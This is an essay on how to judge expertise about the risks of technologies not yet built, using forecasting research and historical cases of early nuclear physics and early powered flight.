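# Who counts as an expert on the risks of a technology that does not yet exist

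## What could make someone an expert on something that has not happened?

People often have to judge the dangers of a technology before anyone has built it. Physicists faced this problem with nuclear energy in the 1930s, and researchers, companies and governments face it now with artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them think that systems far more capable than today's could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Others put the chance close to zero. The people who give these estimates have different claims to expertise. Some build AI systems, some study how disasters happen, and some have done well at forecasting other things, such as elections and wars.

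Nobody can yet check the estimates against what happened, and waiting for the outcome would defeat the purpose of asking. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, pointed out that politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so officials have to decide who counts as an expert before the science is settled. To do that, they need some account of what makes someone an expert.

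### Expertise from repeated cases

People ordinarily become experts by judging many similar cases, soon learning how each one came out, and improving. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when this process produces skill and when it produces only confidence. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that professional intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had spent his studying fire commanders whose intuition went right. The two psychologists expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

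Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein define skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation cues a memory that supplies the answer. This requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could pick out infants with a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. When researchers took them through particular cases, they found that the nurses were using real signs, several of which were not in the medical literature.

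Stock picking fails on regularity because a share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted it. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same class, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. A fire crew can fail on the other condition, the opportunity to learn. In Kahneman and Klein's example, a skyscraper's structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The building still obeys the laws of physics, but nobody on the crew has been able to learn how such a building behaves. Anyone judging an unbuilt technology is in a similar position.

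Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician seemed good at predicting which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions came true because he infected the patients by not washing his hands between examinations.

Experts cannot tell by introspection whether their judgment is reliable, so their conviction is poor evidence that they are right. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain after learning this.

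Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had earlier asked which professions show real skill and which do not. Kahneman and Klein summarise the lists:

| Experts performed well | Experts performed badly | On both lists, depending on the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | nurses, physicians, auditors |

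The professions on the left mostly judge things that do not change, while those in the middle mostly judge what people will do. Shanteau also associated good performance with repetitive tasks and available feedback, and bad performance with unique tasks on which experts disagree. Forecasting the harm from a technology that does not yet exist is a unique task without feedback, and much of it requires predicting how people will behave.

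The right-hand column matters as much as the other two. An auditor may be excellent on accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. They differ a little on how well professionals recognize the limits of their own skill. Klein points to engineers and weather forecasters, who tend to refuse questions outside their competence. Kahneman points to financiers and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements but hardly any on long-term ones, and are confident in the long-term ones anyway. An engineer who trains AI systems faces the same temptation, because they learn within days or weeks whether a design works but may never learn whether a forecast of catastrophe was any good.

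The two conditions apply to intuition, but people can also calculate. Someone with a well-tested causal theory can predict what will happen in a case nobody has seen. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call causal models the staple of physics but often a luxury outside the hard sciences. So a physicist may have good grounds for a claim about a reactor that exists only on paper, as long as the theory covers that claim. People disagree about how far any tested theory covers the behaviour of very capable AI.

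### Doing the work and talking about it

Builders often reply that their critics have never built anything. Whether that is a good reply depends on how much a person can understand without doing the work. Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with people who contribute to it.

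Their main example of the second is Collins, who spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise enough, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had run with "power-recycling", a configuration the full-size detectors would need, and it had not. Barish then conceded that some noise might depend on the configuration, though he considered this a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental problem. After nearly a decade in the field, Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a blind test in which judges compared written answers. The organisers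 had banned mathematical questions and edited out stylistic clues.

Someone outside a field can learn it well enough to press its leaders on a technical point, but this takes a lot of work, and most commentators on a technology have not done it. Collins and Evans warn that a clear popular account makes readers feel they understand a science when they do not.

People without certificates can also be experts. After fallout from the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, government scientists advised on what to do about the sheep. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, and had lived beside a nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans count them as contributory experts whose knowledge in some respects exceeded that of the scientists, who were reluctant to listen. In the same paper, they describe "referred expertise", which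 the manager of a large project gains from earlier hands-on work in a neighbouring science. A reactor-safety engineer who turns to AI might claim something similar.

Engineers have contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, in today's precursors of an unbuilt technology. Nobody has it in the finished technology, let alone in how that technology fails. Interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about the work, cannot fill the gap. Collins and Evans regard it as parasitic because it goes out of date without regular contact with people who do the work. An outsider can learn to talk as AI engineers do about current systems, but there is no community of people experienced in AI catastrophe to learn from.

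### Four questions inside one

Much of the disagreement over who is an expert comes from treating "Is it dangerous?" as a single question. Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking a prediction down until the real point of disagreement is exposed, which makes it much easier to see whose expertise is relevant. For a technology that does not exist yet, dividing the question into four parts is enough to start with.

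Insiders, the people who work on the technology or on the science it directly depends on, are the experts on whether it can be built. They know which obstacles are laws of nature and which are problems that haven't been solved yet.

Insiders know the bottlenecks that affect when a technology will arrive, but the date also depends on money, rivalry and luck, and a historian of technology or a generalist forecaster may know as much about those. Armstrong and Sotala argued from the features of the task that we should not expect anyone to be very good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Their argument does not depend on the data they also reported, in which experts' dates looked no different from other people's. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, with their agreement, that this result came from a spreadsheet error.

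The natural candidates for judging what harm a technology would do are hazard specialists, such as epidemiologists for a new pathogen, radiation biologists for a reactor, and, for AI, the researchers who study how a system might come to act against its operators. Someone can know how a machine works without knowing how it might kill large numbers of people. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch making this point about both nuclear engineers and AI specialists: "You have to be careful about who you call an expert."

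Someone could be an expert on how people would respond to the technology. Governments may regulate it, rivals may race to build it, the public may refuse it, and engineers may fix a fault after a first small accident. Historians and social scientists study these kinds of responses. Generalist forecasters do too, in a way, because most of their questions are about what governments and armies will do next.

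The first two questions together give a probability that the technology exists by some date. Multiplying this by the probability that the technology could do catastrophic harm if it exists, and then by the probability that people would fail to prevent the harm in that case, gives the overall risk. In an invented example, two people agree on 80% for the first figure and 50% for the second, but one thinks the response would fail 40% of the time and the other thinks 2%. Their totals are 16% and 0.8%. Asking more engineers would not close this twentyfold gap, because the two people already agree about everything an engineer knows best. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more elaborate version of this approach on AI risk by asking experts to build networks of smaller questions that bear on the large one.

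### How forecasters keep score

Generalist forecasters have an unusual claim to authority because it rests on their results on other questions, even if they knew little about the subject beforehand. Judging what those results are worth requires a few technical ideas.

A probability forecast gives the chance that a definite event will happen by a definite date, such as a 70% chance of rain in the city tomorrow. The outcome of one forecast shows very little about the forecaster, since rain and dry weather are both compatible with 70%, but the outcomes of many forecasts can show how well calibrated the forecaster is. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts in this way. When the forecast was 80% or higher,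 rain fell only about half the time.

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed what is now the usual score for probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Because the difference is squared, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating and hedging both make it worse.

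In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast, and the forecaster scored 0.095. (Brier's own formula counts rain and no rain separately, so the original figures are twice as large.) Someone with no ability to tell one occasion from another could have said 30% every time and scored 0.21. Saying "no rain" every time would have scored 0.30. The 30% is a base rate, the frequency of an event in a class of similar cases. A sensible forecaster starts from the base rate, and one who cannot beat it has shown no skill at telling the cases apart.

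The word superforecaster comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The questions were mostly geopolitical, looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and were chosen so that a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The winning team, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, put the best 2% of its forecasters into elite groups after the first year, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that these groups then beat all the others. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that these people stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, two years in a row, whereas accuracy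 due to luck would have faded.

This is real skill, and it meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions of many similar questions and prompt answers. But it is hard to extend to catastrophes. Accuracy falls once questions run several years ahead, and an article in Lawfare notes that a base rate may be impossible to construct for unprecedented events. One can count past technologies, past weapons, or past cases of one species displacing another, and each class suggests a different starting number. Scoring also helps little with small probabilities. If one person gives a disaster 1%, another gives it 10%, and nothing happens, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.01. Even over twenty independent questions of that kind, with a true chance of 10% each, there is a 12% probability that no disaster happens and the person who wrongly said 1% scores better. A forecast of human extinction could not be scored if it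 came true, because no one would be left to score it.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, regard rapid feedback as a prerequisite for learning, but expect that the most important questions may take decades to resolve. They leave open how to mix generalists with specialists. One of their remedies is to ask questions about early warning signs, which can be resolved soon. Another is to have two teams of proven forecasters each predict the other's median answer, so that a 25-year question can be scored within days. This method rewards a team for knowing what other good forecasters think, so if both teams share a mistake about engineered pandemics or AI, both will still score well. Karger and colleagues therefore want such scores treated as an imperfect stand-in for accuracy.

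## Were the leading physicists wrong about nuclear energy?

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester, England, that people who expected to get power from atoms were talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin after Hitler came to power, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People often tell this as the story of an outsider who saw what the insiders could not. Whether that is accurate depends on what Rutherford claimed and how much Szilard knew.

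### What Rutherford said

In 1932 two of Rutherford's colleagues at Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* recounts that one newspaper announced this might multiply the available electrical power 160 times. Rutherford disliked such talk, and his remark in Leicester was probably a reply to it.

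Reports of Rutherford's words differ. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the New York Times version, in which he dismissed anyone who thought we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The Times of London, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), had him calling proton bombardment "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". Other reports left out the qualification about present means and knowledge. In *Nature*, A. F. wrote in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) that hopes of power from the atom were "the merest moonshine". In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

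A much stronger version of Rutherford's statement appears in a footnote to Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*. The footnote quotes a 1939 biography in which Rutherford tells the meeting that we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to an extent that would be of commercial value. He may have said both things. He was right about the means available at the time but badly wrong about "ever", since the first reactor ran nine years after the meeting.

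### Why he had reason to say it

Nearly all protons fired at nuclei miss, because a nucleus is tiny compared with its atom and its positive charge repels the positively charged protons. In a lecture in January 1936 Rutherford said that only one proton in a hundred million scored a hit. Each hit on lithium released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy used for single particles). If each proton carries one million electron volts, a hundred million of them carry 10¹⁴ electron volts, and the one that hits releases 1.7 × 10⁷, so the experimenter uses about six million times as much energy as comes out. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives a higher hit rate, about one in a million, but even then the energy used is nearly sixty thousand times the energy released.

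Albert Einstein made the same point by comparing the method to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, went further in January 1936, when he told the Royal Danish Academy that practical atomic energy looked more and more remote as knowledge of nuclear reactions advanced. He was discussing collisions with neutrons as well as charged particles. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and the calculations about proton beams can't be used to defend Bohr's forecast.

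The insiders did not all agree either. After the Leicester speech, the Associated Press asked American scientists for their opinions, and Badash and colleagues report the answers. Isidor Rabi of Columbia University sided with Rutherford, as did two chemists. H. H. Sheldon of New York University refused to believe that physicists had discovered their last new principle. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Sheldon turned out to be right. Lawrence was more hopeful than Rutherford and closer to the eventual outcome, but nuclear energy did not come from better marksmanship.

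The historian John Jenkin, quoted in Backreaction, argues that Rutherford's public scepticism was "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon. Some of the evidence fits this view. In 1916 Rutherford said he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people could live in peace, a fear that Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also attributes to him. Around 1930 he took aside Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this seriously, though Badash and colleagues can't tell whether the remark was more than idle chatter.

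Other evidence counts against Jenkin. In a private letter of 1922, Rutherford told a friend not to worry about atomic explosions, because if they were feasible one would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". In the 1936 lecture, he told the public that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy. He is unlikely to have mentioned this in public if he was trying to hide the route to a bomb. A simpler explanation is that he thought beams were hopeless and was unsure about neutrons.

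### One neutron in, two out

Szilard had taught physics at the University of Berlin but had never worked on the nucleus. As he remembered it, he was crossing Southampton Row in London, annoyed by the newspaper report, when he thought of an element that would emit two neutrons whenever it absorbed one.

Such an element would get round Rutherford's objection because the experimenter would have to supply only the first neutron, and the reaction would produce the rest. Each neutron that entered a nucleus would release two, so the number would double at every step. A colleague of Szilard's, recalling the idea for Web of Stories, counted a thousand neutrons after ten steps and a million after twenty. About eighty doublings would be enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

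In practice, some neutrons escape or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons from each reaction that go on to cause another. After *n* steps, one starting neutron has become *k*ⁿ. After fifty steps, almost nothing is left if *k* is 0.9, but there are more than a hundred neutrons if *k* is 1.1. A power reactor holds *k* at 1, while a bomb needs it well above 1. Size matters because neutrons escape through the surface, and a small lump has a lot of surface for its volume. The smallest lump in which *k* reaches 1 is the critical mass.

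Szilard began applying for patents in March 1934 and assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty, because only the government could keep it secret. It stayed secret until 1949. He correctly saw that the chain had to run on uncharged particles, that the reaction might multiply, and that there was a critical size. The early application also named uranium and thorium as elements that might release energy by breaking up, but he left that passage out of the final one.

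But he chose those two because they emit alpha particles (helium nuclei), as do many elements that are no use in a chain reaction. His favourite candidate was beryllium. The published atomic masses implied that it could break apart and release a neutron with energy to spare, but the mass given for helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. In the final specification, from April 1935, he made the chain depend on clusters of neutrons, which nobody had shown to exist. In one of his examples, carbon absorbs a pair of neutrons and emits a single one, then beryllium absorbs the single one and emits a pair. That chain never branches, so the number of reactions doesn't grow. He hadn't thought of a nucleus splitting in two, and the patent describes neither a bomb nor a reactor that would have worked.

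### Should his colleagues have believed him?

The leading physicists were mostly not wrong. Szilard went to see Rutherford and, according to Badash and colleagues, proposed a chain in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. All of these particles are charged, so the scheme had the weakness Rutherford had described in Leicester, and he was right to reject it. Szilard told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of the office. Badash and colleagues suggest that this reception may have turned his thoughts from charged particles to neutrons, but that is hard to reconcile with Szilard's own memory of having the neutron idea in the street.

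Szilard did describe the neutron version to others. Patrick Blackett, a physicist in London, told him he would have "no luck with such fantastic ideas in England". Szilard wanted £2,000 to build apparatus and hire someone to test all 92 elements. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but couldn't.

A careful physicist in 1934 had good reason to doubt that the right element existed, since Szilard could make a case only for beryllium. The case for paying for the search was stronger, because it was cheap, a positive result would have had enormous consequences, and uranium was on the list of elements to test. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was already firing neutrons at uranium that year. They were splitting it without knowing, and thought they had made new, heavier elements. Someone looking specifically for extra neutrons might have caught the mistake. Michael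 Polanyi, a chemist whom Weizmann consulted, thought the experiment should be done, which seems a better response than either believing Szilard or dismissing him.

### From fission to "ten per cent"

By the end of 1938 Szilard himself had stopped believing in a nuclear chain reaction. His last candidate element, indium, had failed, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. That month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom weighs little more than half as much as a uranium atom, and few scientists had expected a nucleus to lose such a large piece.

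Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a physicist and former colleague who had escaped to Sweden. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a uranium nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid. An incoming neutron makes the drop stretch, the positive charges at the two ends push each other apart, and the drop splits in two. Each split releases about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts in a chemical reaction. When Frisch explained this to Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

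Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 and saw at once that the fragments ought to emit neutrons, because a heavy nucleus contains more neutrons for each proton than a medium-sized one can hold. He cancelled his letter to the Admiralty. When a colleague suggested a chain reaction to Frisch, who had helped identify fission, Frisch supposed there must be too few neutrons, because uranium deposits exist and haven't blown up. Rutherford had reasoned the same way in 1922. The argument does show that ordinary ore doesn't explode in the ground, but it doesn't apply to uranium that has been purified and arranged to sustain a chain reaction.

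Szilard and Fermi were both living in New York by then, and Szilard wanted physicists to keep any results about neutrons secret from Germany. He asked Rabi to talk to Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask what he meant, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and when Rabi pressed him he put it at 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia. The story comes from Szilard, who recorded it about twenty years later.

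*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, argues that even a renowned expert's first intuitions are a poor guide to drastic change. It presents Fermi as dismissing Szilard's idea of a chain reaction when he heard it. In Szilard's own account, Fermi had already thought of a chain reaction independently and discussed it at a meeting in Washington. He understood the mechanism but doubted that the numbers would allow one.

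The 10 per cent forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, which is terrible, but one question is little evidence of whether it was a bad forecast. Szilard had a sound argument that fission would release some neutrons. Nobody could work out from the theory of the time how many, and if the average had been below one per fission there would have been no chain reaction. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon, and by April teams in Paris and New York had estimates of between 2 and 3.5 per fission. The true figure is about 2.5.

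Rabi's objection is about how to act on the 10 per cent estimate, so it holds even if the estimate was good. Szilard described his disagreement with Fermi in much the same way, and more knowledge of neutrons would not have settled it. Both men wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi that meant playing down something that probably wouldn't happen, and to Szilard it meant assuming that it would and taking precautions.

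### How physicists took the news

Badash and colleagues went through the notebooks, letters and newspapers of 1939 and found that the physicists who had failed to predict fission quickly saw what followed from it. John Dunning of Columbia wrote "Here is real atomic energy!" in his laboratory notebook on the night his group confirmed fission. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons. He was soon talking about bombs.

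They were worse at judging how hard it would be to build a bomb. Only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, splits readily when hit by slow neutrons. In April Bohr argued that nobody could separate enough of it, since making a bomb "would take the entire efforts of a country". Szilard thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane. In Britain, Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, didn't believe anyone could make one. Then in the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, where earlier estimates had run to tons. This better calculation by two specialists changed the insiders' minds and revived the British project.

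Badash and colleagues found almost no moral discussion of the bomb in 1939. Most physicists thought it too far off to worry about, and those who did worry mainly feared that Germany would build one first. Szilard's attempt at secrecy nearly worked. Fermi agreed to it in March, and several laboratories agreed to hold back their papers, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. Two days after the team's 22 April paper estimated how many neutrons fission releases, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. By the summer the German army had an office for nuclear research. Szilard had predicted that kind of response. He and his friends also overestimated how far German scientists would get, though Badash and colleagues think their fear was reasonable at the time.

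### Did an outsider beat the insiders?

Szilard was an outsider for about a year. He was a trained physicist who had moved from a neighbouring field, which is close to what Collins and Evans call referred expertise. By the autumn of 1934 he had published two nuclear experiments of his own. Some insiders had similar ideas. According to a story Peierls told decades later, the Soviet theorist Lev Landau was asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction. Landau answered that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons would make it possible. Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his Nobel lecture of 1935. Dunning wrote in his 1939 notebook that he had been thinking about a self-sustaining neutron reaction since the early 1930s.

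Two other people had foreseen atomic weapons long before. Frederick Soddy, a chemist who worked with Rutherford on radioactivity, wrote in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" waiting for a detonator. In 1915 he estimated that a pound of matter could equal 150 tons of dynamite, and warned that people would have to learn to live without war. The novelist H. G. Wells, in *The World Set Free* (1914), described a war in 1956 in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. In a recollection reproduced by the American Institute of Physics, Szilard said he understood the dangers because he had read Wells's book, not because he was wise.

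Neither Soddy nor Wells knew how to release atomic energy, but both reasoned that it existed and that someone would eventually find a way. This reasoning proved right about the bomb, but other people used it to predict bicycle lamps lit by radium and cars that could drive around the world on an ounce of it. J. B. S. Haldane, a British biochemist, expected people to travel to the moon before they had usable atomic energy. Someone who trusted every confident prediction about the atom from 1900 onward would have been wrong for most of the next four decades.

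Robert Millikan, the head of the California Institute of Technology, made the worst judgment of the insiders. He attacked Soddy for frightening the public and wrote that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork", so that people could never do any "titanic physical damage". His scientific argument was that elements able to release energy by breaking up make up less than one per cent of matter. But one per cent of the earth's crust is an enormous amount, and he had overlooked the energy released by joining light nuclei together. Unlike Rutherford, who had made a limited claim based on measurements, Millikan offered a guarantee of safety based on a weak argument.

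The four parts of the risk question separate these people better than the labels insider and outsider do:

| | Could it be built? | When? | How much harm? | How would people respond? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soddy | Right, with no mechanism | Gave no date | Right | Said war would have to end; it did not |
| Wells | Right, with no mechanism | Eleven years late | Right about ruined cities | Right about war, wrong about the world government that followed |
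| Rutherford | Right about beams, unsure about neutrons | Gave no date | Saw the military danger by 1916 | Made no clear forecast |
| Millikan | Wrong | Thought it would never happen | Wrong | Did not think the question arose |
| Einstein | Wrong in 1934 | Gave no date | Right in 1939, once Szilard had explained the chain reaction | Warned Roosevelt, who acted |
| Bohr | Wrong in 1936 | Wrong | Right in 1939 | Underrated what a country at war would spend |
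| Szilard | Right about the chain, wrong about the element | Gave up in the month of the discovery | Right | Right that publishing would alert Germany |
| Fermi | Gave it 10 per cent, then built the first reactor | Expected no early success | Played down the chance of an explosion | Underrated the risk of publishing |

Most leading physicists did best at estimating how much harm nuclear energy could do. Once they had measured the energy in a gram of radium, the estimate required only multiplication, which a novelist could do as well as a Nobel laureate. The separate fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere required harder calculations, which physicists took up only during the war. Predicting whether anyone could release the energy was much harder, because the answer depended on a phenomenon that nobody had discovered. Badash and colleagues point out that the optimists before 1939 were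 all counting on improvements to known processes. The pessimists judged those processes correctly, but sometimes wrongly assumed that their conclusion applied to all methods.

Rutherford knew that how people would respond was hardly a question for physics. In a 1936 lecture, he doubted that even the most imaginative scientist could foresee the ultimate effect of a discovery, except in rare cases. He suggested that the government set up a "Prevision Committee" to work out when a new discovery might harm the public.

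## Why did eminent scientists doubt flight and rockets?

Rutherford was right about the methods physicists had in 1933 but wrong about one that nobody had discovered. The scientists who doubted that people would fly don't have that excuse. On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright, two bicycle makers from Ohio, flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Their machine was made of wood, cloth and wire, had a petrol engine, and used no new substance or force.

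Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous astronomers in America, wrote an article arguing that a flying machine would fail. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates it to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. The article, reprinted in Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), concludes that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Newcomb thought the case was as complete as "the demonstration of any physical fact" can be. Within two years the Wrights had flown 24 miles.

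### Birds as the upper limit

Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, offered a proof in Popular Science Monthly in 1888 that a flying machine was impossible. He noted that no flying animal weighed much more than fifty pounds, though flying animals had been evolving for a very long time. He believed animals were better machines than engineers could hope to build, so a flying machine couldn't weigh more than fifty pounds either. But it would have to weigh at least three or four hundred pounds with its fuel and engineer.

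The weak step in Le Conte's argument is the premise that animals are better machines. Octave Chanute, a civil engineer who had gathered reports of every serious attempt at flight, compared birds and engines by the weight needed to produce one horsepower in the *Conclusion* to *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894). He put birds in ordinary flight at about 20 pounds per horsepower. The lightest steam engines of 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, but by 1894 two experimenters had built engines weighing 10.7 and 8. Le Conte's premise was reasonable when he wrote it, but these engines had made it out of date six years later.

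The Wrights looked at the same animals and drew the opposite conclusion. Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* quotes Wilbur testifying in a lawsuit that people had treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". He and Orville came to doubt this because thousands of animals with very different bodies could fly, which suggested that flight did not depend on one perfect design.

Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the time, gave no argument for his doubts about flight. When an army officer, B. F. S. Baden-Powell, invited him to join the Aeronautical Society, he replied that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning. The quotation site *Lord Kelvin citáty* dates the letter to 8 December 1896 and notes that people often quote it out of context. Although Kelvin was declining an invitation, he meant what he said, and he also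 dismissed the aeroplane in a 1902 press interview quoted by OpenMind, a science website.

### Newcomb's scaling argument

Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), and again in 1903, that enlarging a flying machine makes it less able to hold itself up. Doubling every dimension multiplies its volume, and therefore its weight, by eight (2³), but multiplies the area of its wings, and therefore their lift, by only four (2²).

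Suppose a toy weighs 1 gram and its wings can support 3 grams, so it can carry 2 grams. If every dimension doubles, it weighs 8 grams, its wings support 12, and it can carry 4. If every dimension triples, it weighs 27 grams and its wings support 27, so it can carry nothing. Newcomb expected that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

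The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to exact enlargements of one design flown at one speed. Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, pointed out that a builder could change the design as the machine grew, in effect joining many small machines together. Newcomb replied that this was "quite true" and that his law covered only machines "on the same model throughout". Having conceded this, he should not have claimed a proof that covered every possible machine.

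The Wrights' gliders show how much the concession mattered. Their 1900 glider had 165 square feet of wing and weighed about 52 pounds. Their 1901 glider had the same general design but 290 square feet of wing. Under Newcomb's law it should have weighed about 121 pounds, but it weighed 98, because the brothers did not thicken every part in proportion.

Newcomb also assumed that a wing would be a stiff, solid sheet. In 1901 he said there might be hope of carrying a man if someone found a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. That is about 2.5 kilograms per square metre. The Wrights' 1900 glider, including its frame and front rudder, weighed about 1.5 kilograms per square metre. They had braced its cloth wings with struts and wires, much as an engineer builds a bridge, for about $15.

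Newcomb also left speed out of the scaling law. Lift rises with the square of speed, so a machine doubled in every dimension can still fly if it goes about 1.4 times as fast. It then needs about eleven times the power from an engine eight times as heavy. Size does have a limit, but Newcomb never calculated it. He asked whether any machine large enough to carry a person could hold itself up, and wrote that "we may well hesitate" before saying yes.

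Newcomb's other objections were about safety. He wrote that a machine held up by speed alone would fall "a dead mass" when it stopped, and that any engine failure would be fatal. He was imagining a flat wing ten feet square moving at several hundred feet per second. The Wrights' much larger wings let them fly slowly, and in 1900 they had repeatedly landed their engineless glider on sand at twenty miles an hour without harm to it or the pilot. Newcomb also said that not even the most imaginative inventor had put a workable method of landing on paper, but Chanute had described one nine years earlier, which involved tilting the machine back like a bird to lose speed, then leveling it just before touching down.

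Newcomb argued from history as well as physics. People had tried and failed to fly for centuries, just as mathematicians had tried to square the circle until someone proved it impossible. He warned against reasoning that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". This is good advice, and resembles starting from a base rate. But nearly all the failures he counted came before light engines, so they were weak evidence about the prospects of an inventor who had one.

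### The same law in an engineer's hands

Chanute accepted the law of cubes and squares, and concluded that experimenters should build the smallest machine that would carry one man. To work out whether such a machine could fly, he used other people's experiments to estimate how much weight one horsepower could hold up in level flight, and what share of that weight would be left for the motor after the frame and the man. Multiplying the two gives the most the motor could weigh per horsepower.

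| Type of machine | Weight held up per horsepower | Share left for the motor | Heaviest usable motor, per horsepower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotating screws (a helicopter) | 45 lb | one third | 15 lb |
| Flapping wings | 100 lb | one quarter | 25 lb |
| Fixed wings (an aeroplane) | 100 lb | one half | 50 lb |

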